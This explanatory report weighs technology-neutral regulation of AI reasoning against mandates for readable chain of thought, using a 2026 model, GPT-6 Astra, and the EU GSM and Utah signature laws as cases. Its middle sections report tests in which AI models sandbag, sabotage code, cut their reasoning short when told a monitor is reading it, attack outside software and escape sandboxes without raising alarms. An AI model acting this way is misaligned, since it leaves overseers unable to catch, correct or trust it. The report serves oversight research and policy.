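# Technology-neutral AI regulation and mandates for human-readable reasoning

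## Readable reasoning, latent reasoning and three kinds of rule

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. The most capable ones, called frontier models, work through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought (CoT), before they act or answer. Developers adopted the technique because it made models much better at mathematics and programming. People and monitoring software can also read the chain of thought and see much of what the model is about to do.

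Models' reasoning may not stay readable. Researchers have built models that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that no one reads directly, and some people who study AI safety want developers to slow or stop that shift. A law could require frontier developers to keep their models' reasoning readable. But the usual advice to lawmakers is to regulate what a product does and let engineers decide how to build it.

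### How a model writes its way through a problem

A model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. To choose the next token, it first turns every token so far into a vector, a long row of numbers. The vectors then pass up through a stack of layers, and each layer mixes in information from earlier positions in the text and transforms the result. At the top, the latest position has one final vector, the last hidden state. In the notation of Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, the last step is

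P(next token) = softmax(W·h)

where h is the last hidden state, W is a table of learned weights that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and continues from the longer text.

In the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, information moves up the layers and from earlier positions to later ones, but never down. A result that the model reaches in its top layer can get back to the bottom layer only as the token it has just written, so the text serves as working memory. As Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, any sufficiently long chain of steps has to pass through the written tokens at some point.

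A small model that can manage only one arithmetic step per pass has to guess if it must answer 17 × 24 at once. If it writes "17 × 20 = 340" first, it can read that result in later passes, write "17 × 4 = 68", and add the two numbers to get 408. A frontier model can do this calculation without writing anything down, but it faces the same limit on problems that need more steps than its layers can perform in one pass. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) uses "depth" to mean how far a model can think in a single step, and compares the chain of thought to the working that a person jots down during a hard calculation.

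### Two ways of taking the work out of the text

Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that stays in a model's internal numbers. Hao and colleagues, at Meta and the University of California San Diego, built a version called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Ordinarily, the model converts its last hidden state into a token and reads that token back, but in latent mode it uses the hidden state itself as its next input. A special marker after the question switches latent mode on, and another switches it off when the model should go back to writing.

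The training explains why the result is hard to read. Hao and colleagues began with ordinary worked solutions in English. They then replaced the first written step with one or more continuous thoughts, later the first two steps, and so on, grading the model only on the text that remained. The grading therefore rewarded the vectors for helping to predict the remaining text, not for encoding the deleted sentences, and the researchers note that the model is free to find representations that work better than human language. When they probed the vectors, they found signs that one continuous thought could hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a written sentence commits to one. These experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has since reproduced the method on a model with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training),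 which is still small.

The other departure leaves the written loop alone and changes the stack. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divided their model into an opening group of layers (P), a core block (R) and a closing group (C), and ran the core block repeatedly before each token:

e = P(x)
sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r
p = C(sᵣ)

Here x is the text so far, e its internal encoding, s a state that starts as random noise and changes with every loop, r the number of loops, and p the probabilities for the next token. This design is called recurrent depth, and a model that uses it is also called a looped transformer. The paper's model has only eight distinct layers, of which the first two and last two run once and the middle four repeat. With 32 loops it behaves like a stack of 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers. Training varied the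 number of loops at random, so an operator can use more loops on a hard problem, and it required no worked examples of reasoning.

Each loop adds the computation of another full pass through the core block. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that standard software also stores a separate set of intermediate results for every loop, so memory use grows with the number of loops. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to limit the number of loops, even though they also have one to add some.

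*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) groups written reasoning with Coconut, because both add steps along the sequence, and puts looping on a separate axis, because it adds steps inside the stack. A Coconut model can go through a long stretch of reasoning without producing any text for an overseer to read, whereas a looped model still writes token after token but does more hidden computation for each one.

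A vector can hold far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2¹⁷) conveys at most 17 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A vector of 8,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 128,000 bits. A model would need to write about 7,530 tokens to pass that much information back to itself. The figures are similar for Geiping and colleagues' model, which has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, or 16 bits per token, and an internal state of 5,280 numbers per position, or 84,480 bits at the same precision. One token therefore carries about as much information as one number in the vector. The forum post *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* makes the same comparison.

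These figures are upper limits. A predictable token conveys far less than 17 bits, and a model is unlikely to use every bit of its vectors. Capacity is also only part of the overseer's difficulty, because the numbers in a vector get their meaning from training, whereas tokens come from a list whose entries people already understand.

### A matter of degree

Every transformer does some latent reasoning between one token and the next, so models don't divide into those that reason in text and those that reason in latents, which makes a statute harder to write. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers asked ordinary models two-step questions and recovered the unwritten middle step from the hidden states. A model can keep a full and fluent chain of thought and still do more of its reasoning outside that text than its predecessor did. This is the worry about GPT-6 Astra, a 2026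 OpenAI model that reportedly uses recurrent depth.

The drift doesn't depend on a new architecture either. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that some architectural changes improve a model's reasoning without a CoT, and that lower perplexity in the base model does too. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so developers lower it when they make a better base model. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for this link. If the link holds, models will rely less on their CoT each year even if developers never change the transformer design, and a legal ban on Coconut or on looping would slow the change but not stop it.

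### What the text is worth to an overseer

Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, and whether it is misbehaving, from the evidence available. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes actions, outputs and anything else the overseer can see, so the term covers more than the chain of thought. The overseer is often another model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier model reviews another's actions and the text used to plan them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read the chain of thought.

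Faithfulness is a narrower idea, meaning how far the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers have often measured it as a stand-in for monitorability, but reasoning can have one without the other. For example, a model asked to repair a program might write that it will delete the failing test and leave the fault in place. That note may be a poor record of the computation, omitting most of what led the model to the plan, but a monitor will still catch the cheating. Reasoning can also be a complete and exact record written in a private code that no monitor can read.

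The case for protecting readable reasoning owes most to a July 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, a group of around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK institute and elsewhere. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that people on both sides of the later argument over Astra had signed the paper.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a CoT might reveal misbehaviour. A model cannot finish hard enough tasks without writing out its reasoning, and it tends to write out its reasoning on easier tasks too. The first reason is stronger because it does not depend on the model's habits. They expect many of the worst harms, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, to take planning that the model has to write down. They concede that some dangerous acts may need little reasoning, and that even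 on a hard task the model could leave the incriminating part unwritten.

The record so far is nonetheless encouraging. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. They are plausibly this candid because the simplest form of reasoning training rewards only the final answer, so the model has little to gain from making the text before it look innocent. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of this success came from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from habit, which training can change much more easily.

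Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity "fragile" in their subtitle and describe several ways to lose it. Developers may scale up training that rewards correct answers until the text drifts away from legible English. They may start grading the reasoning itself, for brevity or tone, and so make the CoT reflect the model's decisions less well. Even grading only the answers can put some of this pressure on the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Developers may also adopt architectures that rely less on text. Korbak and colleagues cite Coconut and the looped model of Geiping and colleagues as examples. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had reported from the UK institute's own testing, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

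Korbak and colleagues make fairly modest requests of developers. They ask them to build standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany a new model), and weigh those results when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. A company that chose an architecture without a monitorable CoT would explain the decision in the system card. The paper does not call for legislation, and two of its passages give legislators reason for caution. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that developers show the CoT to users, because legal and reputational risk could then push companies to train the text to look safe, which would spoil it as evidence. They also warn that a firm commitment to preserve CoT in its present form could hinder better safety methods, including some that act on the reasoning directly.

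### Three ways to write the rule

Technology neutrality is the principle that law should address effects or functions without favouring or penalising a particular technology. A speed limit is neutral because it applies to petrol and electric cars alike, whereas a ban on diesel engines is not.

A rule about AI reasoning can sit closer to the speed limit or closer to the ban, depending on its form. The sample clauses below are illustrations, and none of them comes from an actual statute. A design mandate tells the maker how to build the product:

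> A developer shall not deploy a frontier model unless the model does its multi-step reasoning in natural language that a person can read.

This clause is the most direct way to protect the chain of thought, and the least technology-neutral. It is also hard to draft because unwritten reasoning is a matter of degree. A model with a hundred layers already performs many steps before it writes anything, so a strict reading forbids every model on the market. On a loose reading, a looped model complies if it writes fluent notes, however much unwritten reasoning it does between them. The drafter would have to set a limit on unwritten reasoning and find a unit to measure it.

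An outcome requirement states what the product must achieve and leaves the design to the maker:

> A developer shall not deploy a frontier model unless a monitor with access to the model's records detects at least 95 per cent of the sabotage attempts in the regulator's test and raises false alarms on no more than 1 per cent of runs without such attempts.

The percentages are placeholders, because a legislature that wrote numbers into the statute today would be guessing. Under this clause, a model that reasons in vectors could go on sale if its developer had a reliable way to read them. The clause therefore depends on the test of reliability. Korbak and colleagues say that it is unclear what level of monitorability is enough for safety in a given domain, and that a monitor's accuracy does not settle the matter. A monitor that raises many false alarms may still be useful where false alarms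 do little harm, and a monitor with a high score may fail against a model that is trying to evade it.

A disclosure duty makes the developer report facts and leaves its design choices alone:

> Every six months, a developer must publish an independently verified figure for the opaque serial depth of each of its frontier models, including those it uses only internally, along with the results of its monitorability tests.

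Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step. The reporting clause follows *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), which Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, addressed to companies, not lawmakers. The proposal would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. It includes research prototypes on the ground that a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built a product on it. To protect trade secrets, Redwood Research suggests that outside evaluators could check the figures by interviewing employees, with a channel for whistleblowers, without seeing the architecture itself. The weakness of such a duty is that a developer can report a steep fall in monitorability, on time and in full, and still release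 the model.

To impose any of these clauses, a regulator would need an existing or new statute that covers the inner workings of a model, wording that a court can apply to a system that reasons both in readable text and in latent loops, and a way to check compliance by companies that closely guard their architectures. The disclosure duty is the least legally demanding of the three, the design mandate is the hardest to define, and the outcome requirement cannot work until a trustworthy test exists.

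Whether a regulator should impose a design mandate is a separate question. It depends on how much protection readable text gives, what developers would lose by keeping it, and the danger of lock-in, where a rule keeps a technology in use after better ones exist. It also depends on whether latent reasoning architectures will take over at all, which was an unresolved disagreement among the 25 experts Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Loss of Oversight*. If they will not, a design mandate would take little from developers and add little protection. If they will, it could preserve the most informative signal that monitors now have, but developers would give up more as the alternatives improved. AISI has so far kept to voluntary measures. Monitorability is one of its research priorities, yet its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that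 the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

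## GPT-6 Astra and the decline in monitorability at the frontier

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, tested whether models could follow instructions about their chain of thought (CoT), such as writing it entirely in lower case or avoiding a particular word. It used more than 13,000 problems, each with one such instruction attached. A model's CoT controllability is the share of these instructions it follows. A low score is reassuring for oversight, because a model that cannot follow such simple instructions about its reasoning probably cannot keep a plan out of it either. The frontier models in the study scored between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to do so.

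Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, seemed to help, cutting one small open model's score by more than a factor of ten. But the researchers did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low as models improved, so OpenAI committed to publishing the score in the system cards of its future frontier models as an early warning. By September, the score for its newest model was several times higher.

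### The release and the dispute

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next model, Astra, would use recurrent depth, a looped design that adds hidden computation between tokens. TechCrunch's article about that story, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), reported that Astra made only limited use of the technique. Also on 1 September, OpenAI promised in a blog post to do extra monitoring of the model's chain of thought, which Gizmodo thought was vague.

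The critics worried more about Astra's successors than about Astra. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, wrote that he didn't know whether Astra was much less monitorable than earlier models, but he worried that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence until the CoT was useless for oversight. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt thought that hidden reasoning could easily grow faster than written reasoning, until a model did nearly all of its thinking in latent space, and he hoped OpenAI would go no further. The AI safety writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had worked to establish a taboo against damaging the CoT and that OpenAI was now putting that taboo at risk. He thought laws might be necessary to prevent a race to the bottom.

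OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first only to selected customers, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI acknowledged "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models" in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same day. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the 2025 position paper on keeping chains of thought monitorable, said in response to the press reports that preserving chain-of-thought monitoring was a core goal of the company's research. TNW reported that by 5 September he had also warned against a race into unmonitorability. A day later, Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*.

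Pachocki and his critics therefore agree that a race is possible but disagree about whether OpenAI has already joined it. If hidden reasoning makes models better or cheaper, a company that is alone in forgoing it will fall behind. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, find that most frontier developers appear to value monitorability, but that each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without some assurance that its competitors will do the same.

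Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic US senator from Maryland, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the claims surrounding the model and called for a risk assessment of AI capabilities. Davies and Bearman cite the letter as a sign that reporting a fall in monitorability harms a company's reputation. They also point out that OpenAI released the model despite reporting the fall, so the harm may be too small to deter a release. The reports that developers must file in Europe may fail to deter releases for the same reason.

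### What OpenAI and AISI measured

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and invited AISI to run its own tests. The system card has both sets of results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on contest mathematics with no CoT (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions about the CoT that the model followed, in CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
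| Instructions about the CoT that the model followed (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a CoT-only monitor caught after the prompt told the model to avoid detection (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | below 11% |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks (OpenAI) | 73 | 34 |

For the first test, AISI gave the models competition problems and made them answer without writing anything first. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the time a strong student would need for problems the model gets right half the time. Astra's horizon was more than eight times its predecessor's. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result. In December it reported a similar jump, with somewhat higher figures. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of that report, Astra's horizon reached about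 40 minutes, and no earlier model's had passed about 6.

OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off, but the result still matters because a model that can do more without a CoT can also leave more out of the CoT it does write. It is unclear how far skill at contest problems carries over to planning sabotage. AISI did not test whether Astra could evade monitors in practice, and it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

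The rise in controllability is just as steep. Astra's score went up on all eight kinds of instruction in OpenAI's test, although it still fell as the reasoning got longer. In one published example, Astra was told to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. It wrote a few lines about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. That CoT would satisfy a rule requiring models to reason in readable natural language, but an overseer would learn nothing from it about how Astra reached its answer.

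AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. Customers see a summary of the reasoning, not the raw text, and AISI also found that up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks. An outside monitor that depends on the summaries would often have nothing to read, even if the raw reasoning were legible.

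### What monitors caught

To measure how much the CoT helped with monitoring, OpenAI compared a monitor given only the CoT, one given only the model's actions and outputs, and one given everything. It scored each on how often it caught the behaviour in question and how often it correctly cleared runs without it. The two monitors with access to the CoT still did much better than the one without it. But at most lengths of reasoning, both scored lower on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

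Most of the gap came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, sometimes empty, and often left out evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, the gap largely closed for longer ones. This fits the distinction Korbak and colleagues drew between a model's need to write out its reasoning and its habit of doing so, since OpenAI thinks both have weakened. In two test settings, the gap remained even at longer lengths. One of them showed a loss of faithfulness on health questions, where a change in the prompt shifted Astra's answers but the chain of thought gave a reason that looked independent of the change.

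The action-only monitor scored higher on Astra than on its predecessor. Some of that improvement is real, because in two settings Astra disclosed more in its final answers about what had influenced them. But some of it came only from Astra being clumsier at hiding what it had done in one sabotage exercise.

In all of these runs, nobody asked the model to hide anything. OpenAI also ran tests in which it did ask, and the results depended heavily on what the monitor had access to. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. The CoT-only monitor caught every successful attack until the prompt mentioned that a monitor was reading the CoT. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, although the prompt had not told it to evade the monitor, and the monitor missed many of the attacks. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still caught them all. In simulated sabotage of OpenAI's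 own code, a full-access monitor built for the test caught nearly everything, but the system OpenAI actually uses sometimes didn't rate the sabotage as urgent enough to page the security team.

Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is the hardest case for monitors because a deliberate wrong answer looks just like an honest one. The table's fourth row comes from a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. On a programming test, the CoT-only monitor's catch rate for Astra fell to zero. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged in secret. Some of this weakness predates Astra, since the first stage of OpenAI's working monitor caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the multiple-choice test.

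The most encouraging result is that Astra could not hide its work on problems it needed written reasoning to solve. OpenAI gave it mathematics problems that took between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output to solve, and asked it to work on them secretly during a programming job. A full-access monitor detected this every time. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning of that length in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion is largely confined to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. This is a real safeguard for now, but it weakens as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning.

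### Better behaviour and weaker evidence

Astra also behaved better than its predecessor in most of OpenAI's tests. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) described a seesaw in which models may be becoming safer and harder to monitor at the same time. OpenAI relies on the better behavior to justify releasing Astra even though it is harder to monitor. It regards the model's good conduct as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

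Some of the evidence for good conduct comes from the CoT. In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by having a monitor judge the model's chain of thought. If Astra's chains of thought are less likely to contain evidence of misbehaviour, a monitor will raise fewer flags even when behaviour has not improved. The fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be due partly to better behaviour and partly to less revealing chains of thought, and the flag counts alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

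Other tests measured what the models did, and their results are harder to dismiss. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a decoy in 55.4 per cent of runs on very hard hacking problems, while Astra never did. After a reviewing model blocked a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

The outside testers were more cautious. In AISI's simulation of a difficult hacking exercise, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they were more explicit. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, found that Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 50.6 per cent of its runs at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under those conditions were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Apollo could count those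 mentions only because Astra wrote them down, so a model that noticed the test without mentioning it would have looked better.

In an earlier incident, OpenAI agents carried out unauthorised activity against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running at the time. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, inside and outside the company, so it now depends more on reading chains of thought, even though they have become less informative.

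### Architecture, scale and training

OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that Astra uses recurrent depth. According to Davies and Bearman, nobody had confirmed a latent reasoning architecture in any frontier model as of October 2026. When OpenAI discusses monitorability in the system card, it refers only to "any architectural changes" and does not name the technique. A regulator enforcing a ban on recurrent depth would first have to find out whether Astra uses it.

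OpenAI's researchers are quite confident that architectural changes do not explain the rise in controllability, and fairly confident that they did not cause it by grading the CoT directly. They observed that Astra's control over its CoT grew during reinforcement learning, whereas in the March study the same kind of training had reduced a small model's control. The early-warning test worked, but the March study's reassuring result about training did not hold for a much more capable model.

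Pachocki and colleagues examined the causes more systematically in November. They looked at pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models have written. Because monitorability is hard to measure directly, they used two proxies: how much a model can do without a CoT, which indicates whether it needs to write, and controllability, which indicates how far it can shape what it writes. Better text prediction and some architectural changes increased what models could do without a CoT. Reinforcement learning and model-written training data could increase controllability. The researchers call the proxies imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their CoT as developers make them more intelligent.

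Together, these findings suggest that the rise in Astra's controllability came mainly from training. It is less clear why Astra can do more without a CoT. Looping would be expected to help with this, and OpenAI has not ruled it out as a cause, since its statement about architecture covers only controllability. But a larger or better-trained model would also improve without looping, and Astra presumably differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in both size and training. OpenAI's system card does not show how much of the jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes came from looping, size or training.

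The two proxies may be less separate than this suggests. OpenAI found that gains in controllability went along with gains in unwritten ability. A plausible explanation is that a model that has already worked out the answer internally can write whatever the prompt asks for. If so, an architecture that strengthened hidden reasoning could indirectly make the CoT easier to control, even though the control itself developed in training. OpenAI's confidence that architecture was not responsible counts against this, but the company published that conclusion without the comparison behind it.

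OpenAI could settle much of the question by training two models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and comparing how well they reason without writing the steps down once they predict text equally well. If Astra resembles the published research model, whose operator can choose the number of loops, a cheaper test would be to run Astra with fewer loops and repeat AISI's mathematics test. A large drop in its score would suggest that the architecture explains the ability. Only someone with access to the model's internals could run either test, so a legislature that wanted the answer would have to require one of them or give an outside body that access.

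### The same trend at other companies

Reports of looping have centred on Astra, but other companies' models have also become harder to monitor. Google DeepMind said that its Gemini 4 Argon was "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though it described the chain of thought as still legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation. This suggests that a chain of thought can remain readable while the model becomes harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman, who quote Google DeepMind's assessment, report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. The companies use different tests and mostly publish their own results, so nobody can yet say whose models have declined most.

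AISI's December report, by Taylor and colleagues, draws on the institute's tests of models from several developers. According to 凤凰网's summary, recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

In another experiment, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions, not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The rate was 32 per cent for a newer model that AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT. AISI tested a pre-release version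 of Mythos with its safeguards off, and the percentages exclude runs in which the model refused, which for Mythos were 64 per cent of the total. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

Since that monitor never saw the CoT, a rule protecting readable reasoning would not have changed its score. But such a rule might be more valuable if models are getting better at evading monitors that see only their actions, because overseers would then need a second source of evidence more. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the downward trend will reverse by itself.

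### What a rule about architecture could reach

A ban on recurrent depth, or a cap on the number of loops, could limit whatever part of Astra's ability to reason without writing came from its architecture. It could also prevent the outcome Shlegeris and Greenblatt fear most, in which developers keep adding loops until the written reasoning hardly matters. Their argument for acting early assumes that more looping would seriously damage monitorability, and that companies would be reluctant to give up a design once their best products depended on it. It does not depend on looping having made Astra itself much harder to monitor.

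The same ban would not prevent losses of monitorability that come from better text prediction or from reinforcement learning. Preventing the first kind would require restricting general improvement in AI models, which is a far larger intervention. A change in training might fix the second. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its own answer. The stage needs neither human labels nor a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to please a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose CoTs had become less monitorable through, for example, compression or training against a monitor. These were test models used to study the problem, so the result does not show that the method would restore monitorability in a frontier model such as Astra.

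OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the rise in controllability in future training runs, and is working on monitors that read a model's internal numbers directly. It has said it will not accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. The system card does not give a figure for that limit.

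## Two laws that named a technology, on mobile phones and digital signatures

A statute that required AI models to reason in natural language would write one technique into law. The European Community did the same with a mobile phone technology in 1987, and the US state of Utah did so with an electronic signature technology in 1995. The European law helped build a common market but later kept newer networks off some of the best frequencies, and hardly anyone used the Utah law.

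### One phone system for Europe

*Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) recounts that in the 1980s most Western European countries had a single analogue mobile network, which didn't always work with those in neighbouring countries. In 1982 CEPT, a body of European post and telephone administrations, set up a working party called the Groupe Spécial Mobile to write a common digital standard, which became known by the group's initials, GSM. Travellers would be able to use one phone across Europe, and manufacturers could spread their costs over a continent-wide market. But a common phone also needed common frequencies, and some governments were already using parts of the chosen bands for other radio services.

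The Council of the European Communities, in *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987), required member states to reserve 905–914 and 950–959 MHz, or equivalent blocks, "exclusively" for the new service by 1 January 1991. They also had to prepare for the service to occupy all of 890–915 and 935–960 MHz as demand grew, which the Council thought realistic within ten years.

This law, usually called the GSM Directive, was not technology-neutral, even though the name GSM does not appear in it. Article 3 defines the service as one that every member state provides "to a common specification", with speech encoded in binary digits and access for users from other member states. GSM was the common specification that Europe was preparing, and the European Commission later took the view that the law excluded all other systems, although later digital systems could arguably have met the definition too.

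GSM spread quickly. Europe had more than a million users by the end of 1993. By March 1995, when the US regulator finished its first auction of frequencies for comparable digital services, every country in Europe had at least one GSM operator. The Directive was only part of the reason. In September 1987 network operators from 13 countries signed a separate agreement to deploy GSM on the same frequencies, and Pelkmans, in *The GSM standard*, treats governance and coordination among many public and private bodies as central to its success. The Directive added assurance by reserving those frequencies. The ERC (1994), a committee of European radio regulators, reasoned that manufacturers and operators needed confidence before they would invest, and that a designated band would help provide it.

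The United States let each operator choose its own standard. By 2003 three rival digital standards had nearly equivalent nationwide coverage, and customers of one could call customers of another because the operators had connected their networks. One of the three, CDMA, offered more and better data services than GSM. Gandal and colleagues do not say which policy served consumers better, but they point out that both main candidates for third-generation (3G) networks, including the one Europe favoured, used coding methods derived from CDMA. Europe's next standard therefore drew on a technology that Europe had not used in its second-generation networks and that US operators had been free to try.

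### How the band stayed closed

Europe's 3G system, UMTS, had to run at around 2,100 MHz. Lower frequencies travel farther and pass through walls more easily, so a network at 900 MHz needs fewer base stations. An industry news article, *EU move lends helping hand to UMTS900*, reported that building a UMTS network at 900 MHz would cost about a third as much as building one at 2,100 MHz. It also reported a Commission estimate that reusing the 900 MHz band would save the mobile industry up to €1.6 billion. Both figures come from parties that wanted the change, so they may overstate the savings.

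European regulators reported in 2006 that the two systems could share the band if engineers left enough space between their signals, but the reservation stood in the way. The European Commission's 2007 *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* would have repealed the GSM Directive outright, and national ministers reached a general approach on the repeal that November, according to Parltrack's *Mobile and wireless communications system*. The Commission's 2008 proposal of the same title called the Directive "an obstacle to technological progress".

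The European Parliament then delayed the repeal because it wanted to include the matter in a wider overhaul of telecoms law. A parliamentary source told PolicyTracker (*Repeal of GSM directive delayed*, 2007) that the two institutions did not disagree on substance and that the proposal had got caught in a power struggle between them. The Commission withdrew the repeal in November 2008 and proposed an amendment instead. Parliament approved the amendment in May 2009 with 578 votes and the Council followed in July, according to EUbusiness's *Wireless broadband on GSM frequencies* (2009). Member states had until 9 May 2010 to comply. The change took nearly three years from the first proposal, even though all the institutions supported it. Some countries, including Finland, had already started to allow UMTS in the band.

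Law was only one source of lock-in. GSM would have kept much of the band for years without the law, because customers already owned GSM phones and operators had paid for GSM equipment. The Directive blocked operators that were ready to switch, and only another directive could amend it.

*Directive 2009/114/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2009) ended the exclusive reservation. The band is now open to GSM, UMTS, and any other land-based system that can coexist with GSM under technical conditions set by the Commission. The directive is only partly neutral, because it defines GSM and UMTS by the numbers of their published standards and requires any other system to show that it will not disturb GSM. But the Commission can admit another system by its own decision, without sending the law back through Parliament.

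### Utah's certificates

Utah chose a kind of digital signature as the way to prove who had signed an electronic document. The signer holds two mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. The signer's software computes a short fingerprint of the document and transforms it with the private key. Anyone can check the result with the public key, and the check fails if the document has changed. A successful check shows that the holder of the private key signed, but not who that person is. A certification authority therefore issues a certificate, an electronic statement that a particular public key belongs to a named person.

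Under the Utah Digital Signature Act of 1995, the state licensed certification authorities, and a signature backed by a certificate from a licensed authority could satisfy a legal requirement for a signature. The Act, which the legislature largely rewrote in 1996, also set rules for issuing and revoking certificates. Government Technology's *Digital Signature Law Inked* presented it as a model that states across the country were following. But lawyers were soon arguing over the basic design. FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and "Digital Signature" Legislation* lists among the open questions whether states should license certification authorities at all and whether the country would end up with 50 inconsistent laws.

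Biddle (1997) objected in *Legislating Market Winners* that such laws imposed one view of electronic commerce on a market that had not yet settled on any. The laws tried to determine who should pay when a signature turned out to be false, and he thought other business models could solve that problem. He wanted legislators to remove specific legal barriers and leave the rest to the market. Melling replied in *Washington's Electronic Authentication Act* that a legislature could avoid picking winners by writing default rules that the parties to a contract could replace with their own.

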